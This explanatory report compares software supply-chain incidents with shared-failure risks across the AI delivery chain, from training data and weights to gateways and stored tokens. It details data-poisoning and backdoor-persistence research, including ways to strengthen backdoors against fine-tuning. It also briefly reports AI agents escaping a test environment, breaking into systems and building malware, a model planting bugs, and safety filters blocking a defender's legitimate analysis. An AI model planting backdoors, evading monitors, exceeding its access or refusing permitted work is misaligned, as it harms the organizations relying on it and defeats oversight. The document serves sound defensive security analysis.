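CrowdStrike caused worldwide computer failures in July 2024 with no attacker involved. Its Falcon security software runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where one error can crash the whole computer. Falcon also frequently receives small files with rules for recognizing new kinds of attack.

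CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of rule with 21 input fields, for which Falcon supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. On July 19 a new rule required a specific value there, so Falcon read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. The program that checked new rules had approved this one because it was also written for 21 values.

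The miscount had been on customers' machines since February 28 and went undetected through a stress test and several successful updates. Context-dependent misalignment could similarly go undetected through testing and normal use.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, it crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts this at less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. The update did not affect Macs, Linux machines or computers that were offline during those 78 minutes.

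Some customers had stayed one or two versions behind to avoid this kind of accident. This did not protect them, because the delay applied to the Falcon program but not to the rule files. CrowdStrike has since given customers more control over these files and begun releasing them in stages.

The supplier withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it, but people had to repair many of the others by hand. They had to start each computer in safe mode and delete the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google*. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers and experts to help. By July 29, ten days after the faulty update, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online.

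### Why the outcomes differed

| Case | Possible victims | Actual victims | First release to discovery | Human work per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Up to 18,000 customers | About 100 | About 8 months | High |
| NotPetya | M.E.Doc users and companies connected to them | No reliable count | 11 weeks | Little or none |
| Kaseya | 800,000 to 1,000,000 small businesses | 800 to 1,500, perhaps more | Same day | Low |
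| XZ Utils | Users of a few Linux versions | None known | 5 weeks | Not known |
| CrowdStrike | Windows machines running recent versions of Falcon | 8.5 million machines | Within 78 minutes | None |

Harm that occurred automatically spread widely but was noticed at once. The SolarWinds attackers stayed hidden for months, but only by leaving most of their access unused. M.E.Doc's attackers kept their backdoor hidden for weeks, then gave it up to carry out a single widespread, destructive attack.

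These cases probably understate how long a compromise can last, because the table includes only attacks that someone discovered. Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor after noticing a half-second delay, which suggests that it could easily have gone undiscovered and been left out of the table.

### What carries over to AI agents

Human labor limited what the SolarWinds attackers could do. AI agents could ease that limit by choosing targets, adapting tools to each machine and exploring unfamiliar networks in many places at once. Claude models have broken into other organizations' systems during misconfigured security tests, but these few incidents don't show that agents could work unnoticed inside thousands of networks.

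If the attackers had altered a model instead of a network tool, they might not have needed agents of their own. The hospital, the bank and the software firm would already be running agents with credentials, instructions and some knowledge of the local systems.

Stealth would still limit an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Suppose each victim independently has a probability d of noticing the intrusion. The chance that none of n victims notices is

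(1 − d)^n

If each victim independently has a 1% chance of detecting an attack, an attacker with 100 victims has a 37% chance of staying hidden, but with 1,000 victims the chance is about 0.004%. A single discovery can expose the whole campaign, because the victim can tell everyone else what to look for, as FireEye did when it published rules for detecting the SolarWinds backdoor.

The two limits are connected because much of the attackers' labor went into avoiding detection. Agents that made unique tools for every machine with little effort might reduce d to 0.1%, which would give the attacker a 37% chance of staying hidden among 1,000 victims. Even then, an attacker who tried to use all 18,000 footholds would almost certainly be caught.

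An attacker who is willing to be discovered after one strike has much less need for stealth. The NotPetya attack of 2017 was of this kind and did not use AI, so AI agents would add little to simple destruction. They could add more to crimes that must be tailored to each victim, such as reading a company's correspondence and then requesting a believable payment. Until now, a criminal would have needed a very large staff to do that at thousands of companies in one day.

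Software updates are an imperfect guide to altered models because models behave less predictably. Ordinary code is largely deterministic, and CrowdStrike's file had the same effect on many machines. Copies of an altered model might show the altered behavior at a bank but not at a hospital. A well-trained backdoor with a precise trigger would be more predictable, but still less so than the CrowdStrike fault, which came from a missing value in a list.

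An altered model also has less direct power than the SolarWinds backdoor, which could run programs, delete files and restart the computer by itself. The model would depend on the scaffold's tools and credentials, so the hospital's invoice limit would still apply. The bank has less protection because its patching agent can write to every laptop, much as Falcon's updates could reach every machine that ran Falcon.

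Investigators would find a model harder to analyze, however. FireEye analyzed the SolarWinds backdoor and listed all 18 of its commands, so victims knew what it could have done. Researchers cannot yet derive a complete list of a model's possible behaviors from its weights.

Repairing the model itself could be quicker than repairing the computers that CrowdStrike crashed, because the provider of an API-served model can restore the previous version on its own servers. But this would not remove intruders who had already got in, just as installing the clean version of Orion did not.

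## How could an AI model or its delivery chain be changed for all customers at once?

An AI agent's behavior depends on its model's weights and on the rest of the AI delivery chain, which runs from the training data to the customer's computers. A change almost anywhere in this chain can reach many organizations at once. The hospital's purchasing agent runs on a model whose weights came from training data. The provider may add its own instructions before the hospital's, and its serving software runs the model and returns the answers. A gateway library may pass requests from the hospital's scaffold to the provider. If the hospital bought a ready-made agent, a client program on its computers does the scaffold's work. Another company may store the tokens that give the agent access to the hospital's other systems.

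Attackers have stolen tokens and tampered with gateway and client software, but none is publicly known to have altered the weights of a leading model served through an API.

### Training data

Almost anyone can try to alter training data, because developers collect much of it from the public web. In data poisoning, an attacker plants text there to teach the model something harmful, such as a backdoor. Earlier researchers usually assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

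*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents in the training text, not their percentage. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

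Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. An earlier study had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%. With 260 billion tokens of training text and an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, that would have required

260,000,000,000 × 0.001 / 1,680 ≈ 155,000 documents

One person could put 250 pages online without much trouble, whereas 155,000 would be a large project.

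The result also held for fine-tuning, the later training on selected examples that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests only when the request included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than whether the training data contained 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. Without the trigger, the model refused harmful requests as usual and did about as well on standard tests.

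The study is much weaker evidence that someone could plant a useful backdoor in a leading commercial model. A model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards, and making it write gibberish is nearly harmless. A backdoor that made the bank's patching agent install an attacker's program would be more complex and might need many more documents. The researchers also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that companies do before releasing a model.

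*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that some backdoors survive safety training. Its models wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. But the researchers had trained these backdoors in directly, after pretraining. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on persistence inconclusive. In one of their experiments, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Detection is also uncertain. In an Anthropic exercise, an audit missed a model that planted bugs, but monitoring caught it.

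A backdoor's trigger determines how many deployments would fail together. If the trigger is a secret phrase, the attacker still has to get that phrase into each agent's input, as with prompt injection. If the trigger is a date, the backdoor would activate on the same day in every deployment that includes the date in the model's input.

Poisoned data takes months to reach customers, because it arrives only with a newly trained model. It can affect every version that the developer trains on the same dataset. Customers can't inspect the data, and they would see nothing unusual until something activated the backdoor.

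### Weights

Normally only the provider's staff can change the weights of an API-served model, but a change can reach every user within two days. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

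OpenAI had made several training changes that each looked like an improvement. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the reward signal that had limited flattery.

The update did well in most tests, and the small group of users who tried it early liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and went ahead with the release. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

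About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when an update made GPT‑4o overly flattering, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A provider can therefore change a model for a very large number of people before understanding the effects. The error was short-lived because the flattery showed up in ordinary conversations. Users would have been much less likely to notice a version that misbehaved only when it had write access to a bank's laptops.

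In October 2026, criminals twice broke into the systems of Fireworks AI, a smaller company that trains and runs models for more than 10,000 customers (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The data they accessed included a few customers' unfinished model weights (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, on the Chinese site DoNews). Both accounts describe theft but not tampering. An intruder who could also write to such files could alter a model before its owner deployed it.

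### The provider's instructions

In their own products, providers usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's input. Changing this text requires no training, so it is the quickest way to change how a model behaves. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce GPT-4o's flattery before it started the slower work of replacing the weights.

A short instruction can also unexpectedly worsen a model's performance. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added one to Claude Code that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

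The instruction reduced coding quality in three model versions at once, because Claude Code sent all of them the same text. It did not affect organizations that call the model through the API and write their own instructions. If the software firm had built its code reviewer that way, the reviewer would have worked as before, even though it ran on the same weights.

Someone can also tamper with a system prompt deliberately. In May 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said someone had changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok on the social network X without authorization. Users noticed the same day because Grok was bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts.

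### Serving software

The same weights can give different answers if the software that runs them has a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and September 2025.

One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests from August 5. A routine change on August 29 increased the share, which peaked at 16% for one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Some users had much more trouble than others because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

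Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. It affected three models on Anthropic's own service but none on the other companies' clouds. The remaining fault came from a compiler, the program that prepares code for a particular chip. This fault sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly two other models. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

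These faults were partial shocks. They came from one company and affected several model versions, but an organization's exposure depended on which cloud, chip and server handled its requests. Two customers who compared their experiences might well have concluded that their problems were unrelated, or that only one of them had a problem.

Anthropic itself took weeks to find the causes. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company did not open an investigation until late that month. Its standard tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

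An attacker who controlled the serving software could alter answers for chosen customers without changing the weights, and customers would have even less information to work with than Anthropic did. The Fireworks intruders are not known to have done this. 杨 reports that Fireworks found no evidence that the intruders had obtained prompts or answers from its serving systems.

### Gateway libraries

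A gateway library lets a scaffold call models from many providers through one interface, so it often has access to the keys for all of them. LiteLLM is a widely used example. Its maintainers publish each version on PyPI, a public collection of software packages from which other programs can download the latest version automatically.

On March 24, 2026, attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process and put two altered versions on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that these were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. The maintainers think the attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own software.

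The altered versions of LiteLLM searched a machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, then sent them to a web address that contained LiteLLM's name but did not belong to the project. An organization could have its credentials stolen without having chosen LiteLLM, because some agent frameworks install it as a component. Organizations that had set their software to use only an older version of LiteLLM were safe, as were users of its cloud service and its official packaged version.

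A bug in the attackers' code exposed them by starting new processes until the machine crashed, according to the security company Trend Micro. Trend Micro thinks nobody would have noticed the theft without this bug. Defenders were lucky that the attackers' code had a side effect, as they were with the half-second delay in XZ Utils.

The LiteLLM attack exposed credentials without changing any model. But some of the malicious code was in the part of LiteLLM that carries traffic between scaffolds and models, so the attack could also have changed an agent's instructions or a model's replies, whichever company's model the organization used.

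### The agent client

A client such as Claude Code is a scaffold that runs on the user's computer, and the vendor can change it with a software update.

On March 26, 2026, Anthropic released an update that was supposed to make Claude Code discard old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it discard reasoning again at every later step of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done what it did, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The update had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10.

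The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own agent products but, like the later change to the system prompt, did not affect the API. Nobody has linked the bug to serious damage. But an agent that forgets its reasons halfway through making changes to a bank's laptops could cause serious damage even without an attacker or a fault in the model.

Criminals have tampered with client software too. Fireworks, a company that runs AI models, held a key from the coding tool Cursor, and the October 2026 intruders used it to open a store of records from coding agents. David (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the records contained credentials, which led to a tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace cache, a stored copy of add-on programs meant for programmers' computers.

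### Stored tokens

Many AI products work inside other companies' software using stored OAuth tokens, which are credentials that let one service act in another on a customer's behalf without the customer's password. A thief who copies a vendor's stored tokens gets the same access at once, without having to change the model or its delivery chain.

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept records about their customers. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from these businesses' Salesforce accounts from about August 8 to August 18, 2025. One of the attackers' programs used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which suggests that they had automated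 the theft across organizations. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

That is about seven times as many organizations as the SolarWinds attackers are thought to have exploited, although "potentially affected" is a looser measure than "exploited". The thieves mainly wanted more credentials. They searched the exported records for passwords and cloud service keys, which could have given them access to systems well beyond Salesforce.

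On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token, which ended this access for all customers at once. Revoking the tokens could not recover the stolen data or the passwords in it. Eight days later, Google warned that the theft also involved other services connected to Drift and advised all Drift customers to treat every token they had stored in Drift as compromised.

The attackers could steal tokens belonging to the 700 organizations because a shared vendor stored them. They did not need to alter Drift's model or send it a misleading prompt, and the same theft would have worked if Drift had contained no AI.

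Thefts of this kind continued in 2026. In April, attackers used the access that an employee of Vercel, a cloud company, had granted to an outside AI tool. Field Effect's *Vercel confirms supply-chain breach linked to third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that the attackers reached some of Vercel's internal systems with valid permissions. Trend Micro traces the attack to malware that infected the device of an employee at Context.ai, the tool's maker, about two months before Vercel disclosed the breach. It also notes that intruders who use legitimate permissions rarely trigger standard alerts. According to David, the same thing happened at Uber, where an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's license data without setting off Uber's alerts.

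The Fireworks breach affected several well-known companies. But the intruders obtained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, according to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026).

Some thieves want API keys for AI models, which they can use or resell at the owner's expense. In October 2026 an intruder may have obtained the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys that users had saved in Console, a hosted service of the coding tool OpenCode. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that the breach involved 1.4% of Console users, but not those who kept their keys only on their own machines. One user claimed to have lost $1,700. Deleting a key from Console did not disable it, so each owner had to revoke it with the provider. A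 stolen key doesn't by itself give a thief access to the owner's other systems.

### Which links attackers have used

| Link | Who can change or misuse it | Time to reach customers | Can customers notice? | What it affects | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose text the developer collects | Months | Hardly, before the trigger | All versions trained on the data | Experiments |
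| Weights | Provider's staff, or an intruder | A day or two | Only if ordinary behavior changes | Usually one version | Theft, but no known tampering at a leading provider |
| Provider's instructions | Provider's staff, or an intruder | Hours | Only if ordinary behavior changes | All versions in one product | Unauthorized edit at xAI |
| Serving software | Provider's and cloud companies' staff, or an intruder | Hours to days | They see symptoms but not the cause | Several versions, unevenly | No known tampering |
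| Gateway library | Maintainers, or a thief with their credentials | Minutes | Rarely | Every model behind the gateway | LiteLLM |
| Agent client | Vendor, or whoever controls its downloads | Hours to days | They see symptoms but not the cause | All versions in one product | Extension in Cursor's cache |
| Stored tokens | Anyone who steals them | At once | Rarely, because use looks normal | Connected accounts, whatever the model | Drift, Vercel, Uber |

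Attackers have mostly used the parts of the delivery chain that give quick results. A stolen token works the same day, and its value is easy to judge. Poisoning a model may require only a few hundred documents, but the attacker then has to wait for a company to collect them, train on them and release the model, without knowing whether the backdoor survived.

The pattern may also exist partly because some attacks are harder to detect. The Drift attackers tried to cover their tracks, but Salesforce's logs still held evidence of the theft. A backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves no such record. The lack of known attacks on training data and weights is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a similar lack of known token thefts would be.

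News coverage can also make the delivery chain look more heavily attacked than it is. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) listed WorkOS, a login provider, among companies with AI-linked breaches. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) later identified the intruder as a security researcher's AI agent. The agent had escaped its testing environment and reached an internal tool, but nobody had altered anything on its way to customers.

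The thefts of 2025 and 2026 support the claim that one event at an AI supplier can expose hundreds of organizations. They provide no evidence that copies of a model would misbehave together, because the models played no part in them. Securing model weights would not have prevented the Drift or LiteLLM thefts, and revoking tokens would not repair an altered model.

An API-served model is also harder for customers to check than ordinary software. A company that downloads a signed update can at least confirm that it has the file the supplier signed. An API customer receives only the model's answers, so it has no file to check and must rely on the provider to tell it which weights, instructions and serving software produced them.

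## Do open-weight models carry a different shared risk from models served over an API?

Open-weight models carry a different shared risk because an API provider can change or repair a model for all its customers at once, whereas a downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it. If the hospital, the bank and the software firm each keep a copy of an open-weight model on their own machines, no supplier can put a backdoor into all three copies overnight. But if the copies already contain a flaw, each organization has to fix or replace its own.

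Organizations can also rent an open-weight model from a host, a company that runs published models on its own servers. The table compares the three arrangements.

| Question | API-served model | Open-weight model on the owner's machines | Open-weight model rented from a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the model? | The provider, for everyone | Each owner, for its own copy | The host, for its customers |
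| How fast does a change spread? | Hours to days | Weeks to years | Hours to days at that host |
| Who can watch its use across customers? | The provider | Nobody | The host, for its customers |
| Who can stop it? | The provider, for everyone | Each owner, for its own copy | The host, but customers can move |
| How long do old versions survive? | Until the provider retires them | As long as anyone keeps a copy | Until hosts drop them |
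| Who can study it for weaknesses? | Staff fully, outsiders only by sending requests | Anyone, in private | Anyone, in private |

### Changing, watching and stopping a model

An API provider controls the model that all its customers use, which creates a shared risk but also lets the provider respond to it. OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users an update that made the model overly flattering, then withdrew it within a week. A provider can also compare requests from thousands of customers and notice a pattern that no single customer would see, though privacy rules limit what its staff may read. If necessary, it can switch off a version for everyone.

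Unlike an API customer, a bank that downloads an open-weight model can check the file against the published hash and keep using exactly that file. A matching hash shows that the bank has the same weights as other users, but not that the weights are safe.

Nobody can monitor every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing these models, counts downloads, but *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) points out that a company can download a model once and run a large deployment from that copy. If a model approved one strange invoice at each of a thousand hospitals, no one would have the records to connect the approvals.

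No one can stop all the copies of an open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that once a developer has released a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall it. The institute also lists benefits of open weights, including private hosting and some kinds of safety research.

Central control can also stop customers from doing legitimate work. After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attacker's commands with leading models through commercial APIs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safety filters blocked these requests because the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the attack records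 inside the company.

### How fast changes spread and how long old versions last

Slow updating gives people time to discover a bad release, but it also prolongs the life of a known flaw. Suppose 10,000 organizations run their own copies of a model, and each week 5% of those that have not yet switched to the newest version do so. If the new version contains a backdoor and someone discovers it after four weeks, the number that have installed it is

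10,000 × (1 − 0.95⁴) ≈ 1,850

If 10,000 organizations run their own copies of an open-weight model, and 5% of those still on the old version switch to a new one each week, a flaw in the new version reaches them gradually. An API provider could have given it to all 10,000 on the first day. But if the old version has the flaw and the new one repairs it, about half of the organizations still have the flaw after 14 weeks, and about 700 still have it after a year. An API provider could have repaired all 10,000 within days. The 5% is invented, but any steady rate of switching slows both the spread of a new flaw and the repair of an old one.

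Old open-weight models remain popular. Alibaba released its Qwen2.5 series in September 2024 and the successor, Qwen3, in April 2025. *ABLE* (2026), a paper on how language models relate to one another, lists 6.4 million downloads for the standard Qwen2.5 assistant with 7 billion weights and 4.4 million for the similar-sized Qwen3 model. It doesn't state the period, but Lambert and Brand count 134 million total downloads of the older model, so the 6.4 million probably covers a recent month.

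API customers may also prefer an old version, as many of OpenAI's large customers did, but they can use it only while the provider offers it.

### Searching for weaknesses

Outsiders can look for weaknesses in an API-served model only by sending it requests, which cost money and which the provider can record, limit or block. Someone with the weights can try millions of inputs in private and examine the model's internal calculations. Defenders benefit too, because independent researchers don't need the developer's permission to test the same file that organizations use.

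Weaknesses that an attacker finds by privately testing a published model can also work against models the attacker has never used. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that such weaknesses often carried over to fine-tuned and compressed versions of the published model, and in many cases to other model families. The paper studied text that makes a chat model answer harmful requests, so the result may not hold equally for prompt injection against agents.

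Open weights also matter for some products that customers use only over a network. Cursor built the Composer 2 model for its coding tool on the open-weight Kimi K2.5, so an attacker can practice on Kimi K2.5 before attacking Composer 2. Cursor trained the model much further, which may have removed some of Kimi K2.5's weaknesses and introduced others.

### What derivatives inherit from their parent

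A derivative is a model that someone makes by modifying or imitating another model, its parent. Its weights differ from the parent's, but a flaw in the parent can still be a common cause of failures in many derivatives if they inherit it.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, put a backdoor into three Qwen coding models. When an agent read a certain comment in code, it would send a file that can contain passwords to an attacker's server. The researchers then trained each model further, as a developer unaware of the backdoor might. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 records of ordinary programming work and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds at a task.

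Before the developer's training, the backdoor worked in all 100 test cases. The table shows how often it still worked afterwards, for the original backdoor and for one the researchers had strengthened before release.

| Model size (weights) | Original, after fine-tuning | Original, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
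| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning did most of the cleaning, and reinforcement learning did almost none. A backdoor's loss is a number that is low when the backdoor works well. Each step of clean fine-tuning changes this loss by a small amount, so that approximately

new loss ≈ old loss − η (g_b · g_c)

where η is the size of the step, and g_b and g_c are the gradients for the backdoor and for the clean examples. A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would increase a loss fastest. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and clean training weakens the backdoor. An attacker can therefore make a backdoor last longer by starting with a very low loss or by reducing this conflict. Zhan and colleagues did both without using the developer's data, though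 they assumed that the attacker knew what kind of work and which scaffold the developer had in mind.

Even an 8% success rate could be useful to an attacker who can plant the comment in many places. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%.

But a developer looking for a good base model would probably have rejected the largest model in this experiment. It solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard programming test before the researchers added the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards, and the later training did not restore its ability. A skilled attacker might avoid this loss of quality, but Zhan and colleagues did not show how to do this with a strong model.

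Other experiments suggest that how well later training removes a backdoor depends heavily on both the backdoor and the training. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that a backdoor in a customer-service agent still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, and that one in a web-browsing agent worked every time. Only 70 of the customer-service agent's 5,000 examples involved airline tasks, and the rest came from a general collection, which may explain why the backdoor survived.

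In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input triggered a backdoor that made the model reveal its confidential system prompt. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles almost as accurately as one fine-tuned from a clean model (91.55% versus 91.68%), so a normal quality check would not have exposed the backdoor.

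Many owners also quantize a model, storing each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that become active only after this step and need no trigger in the input, so tests of the original file would not find them. Such a backdoor could affect every owner whose quantization method activates it, but no others.

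Distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", removes ordinary backdoors fairly well. Their triggers are usually rare words that hardly appear in the training text, so the student never learns the teacher's response to them. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six models with known backdoors, and each backdoor worked less than 6% of the time in the student. They then designed triggers from several common words that seldom occur together. With these triggers, students gave harmful answers up to about 60% of the time, compared with about 10% for most students of clean teachers.

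These experiments suggest that inheritance is a real possibility, but they don't show that any popular open-weight model contains a backdoor. They also used models with at most 30 billion weights, while the leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions or more.

### How concentrated open models are

A flaw in the Qwen family could reach more derivatives than a flaw in any other open family. Lambert and Brand counted 942 million downloads of Qwen models by March 2026, about 46% of the 2.04 billion downloads of the leading open language models. Meta's Llama had just over half as many downloads as Qwen. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives on Hugging Face came from Qwen models and 11% from Llama.

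Download counts greatly overstate how many organizations share one set of weights. A model family's downloads are spread across many models, with 66 in Qwen3 alone. Hugging Face also counts any request for a model's files as a download, so a program that fetches the same model for every automated test can add thousands. About three-quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which are cheap to run but unlikely to be used to administer a bank's laptops. Among models with more than 250 billion weights, which are better suited to difficult agent work, DeepSeek, not Qwen, has the largest share of downloads, at 47%.

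The result also depends on which models researchers count. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) removes duplicate downloads and covers every kind of model on Hugging Face, including image generators, and it gives Qwen a share of only 4.6%. Neither study counts privileged agents, so both are better evidence of which parent models developers choose than of how many organizations one flaw could harm.

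### Renting from a host

A company that hosts open-weight models has much of the same control as an API provider. It can replace a file, alter the standing instructions, monitor requests or stop the service. An error in its serving software can cause simultaneous failures for customers that use different models. Criminals broke into one such host, Fireworks AI, in October 2026.

Customers using an open-weight model can move to another host that runs the same weights, an option Claude and GPT users lack. This helps if the host has failed or someone has broken into it, but not if the flaw is in the weights.

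Use of rented models is also concentrated, though the leaders change quickly. Two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, handled up to 75.6% of the tokens in June 2025 in Lambert and Brand's data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. Their share had fallen to 31.1% by January 2026. A Xiaomi model released in December 2025 reached 27.2% within a month. Llama's share fell from 37.4% to zero in seven months, even though people kept downloading Llama models.

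These figures cover only the ten most-used open models each month and don't identify the hosts. They suggest that renters abandon old models much faster than owners do, so flaws don't last as long among renters, but new ones can spread quickly.

### Tampered repositories and model files

An attacker who altered a popular model on Hugging Face could reach everyone who downloaded it before someone noticed. Saved copies would not change, but some programs download a model again whenever they need it. In February 2026, people and programs downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times, or about 5.5 million times a day. Many of these were repeat downloads, so the number of organizations was far smaller.

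The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face came close to this scenario. The attacker was a system of AI agents, and OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were involved, according to Fortune (2026). The agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered public models or datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean. The break-in showed that an attacker might reach many organizations through Hugging Face, but it caused no known shared failure among users of open models.

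Attackers can also publish harmful files of their own. On November 24, 2026, a new account on Hugging Face offered what looked like a small, fine-tuned Llama model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the model's files contained a program for stealing credentials, which ran if a user allowed the model's own code to load. An AI agent had built the model, and it exposed its own keys by running the program on its machine 14 seconds after the upload. The same account later posted another harmful model, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The site disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of real victims.

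This kind of attack resembles a tampered software package more than an altered model, because the harmful code ran before the computer read any weights. It reached only people who chose an unknown derivative, while a change to an official Qwen or Llama file would reach many more people.

### How easily attackers hijack agents on open models

Official tests have found large differences between open models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that DeepSeek's models were less secure than US models. In CAISI's hijacking tests, attackers could more easily get agents running on DeepSeek models to send phishing emails, run malware and hand over users' login details.

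GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a simulated office in which an agent read emails, calendar entries and documents containing hostile instructions. CAISI selected the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and situation, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated attacker also wrote new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open models, but fewer than the closed US models. The automated test covered only one harmful task and one way of delivering the attack, so the ranking could differ in other settings.

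The comparison with closed models also doesn't show which weights are more resistant, because CAISI tested the US models with their providers' additional safeguards switched on and the open models without any. It does fairly reflect what customers get by default. If the hospital runs GLM-5.2 itself, it has to add its own filters. These may be worse than a large provider's, but an attacker can't study them by becoming a customer of the same provider.

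CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users. It warns that tests through Z.ai's API or another host could give different results, especially for security. An official score therefore applies to the file and configuration tested, and not necessarily to every deployment under the model's name.

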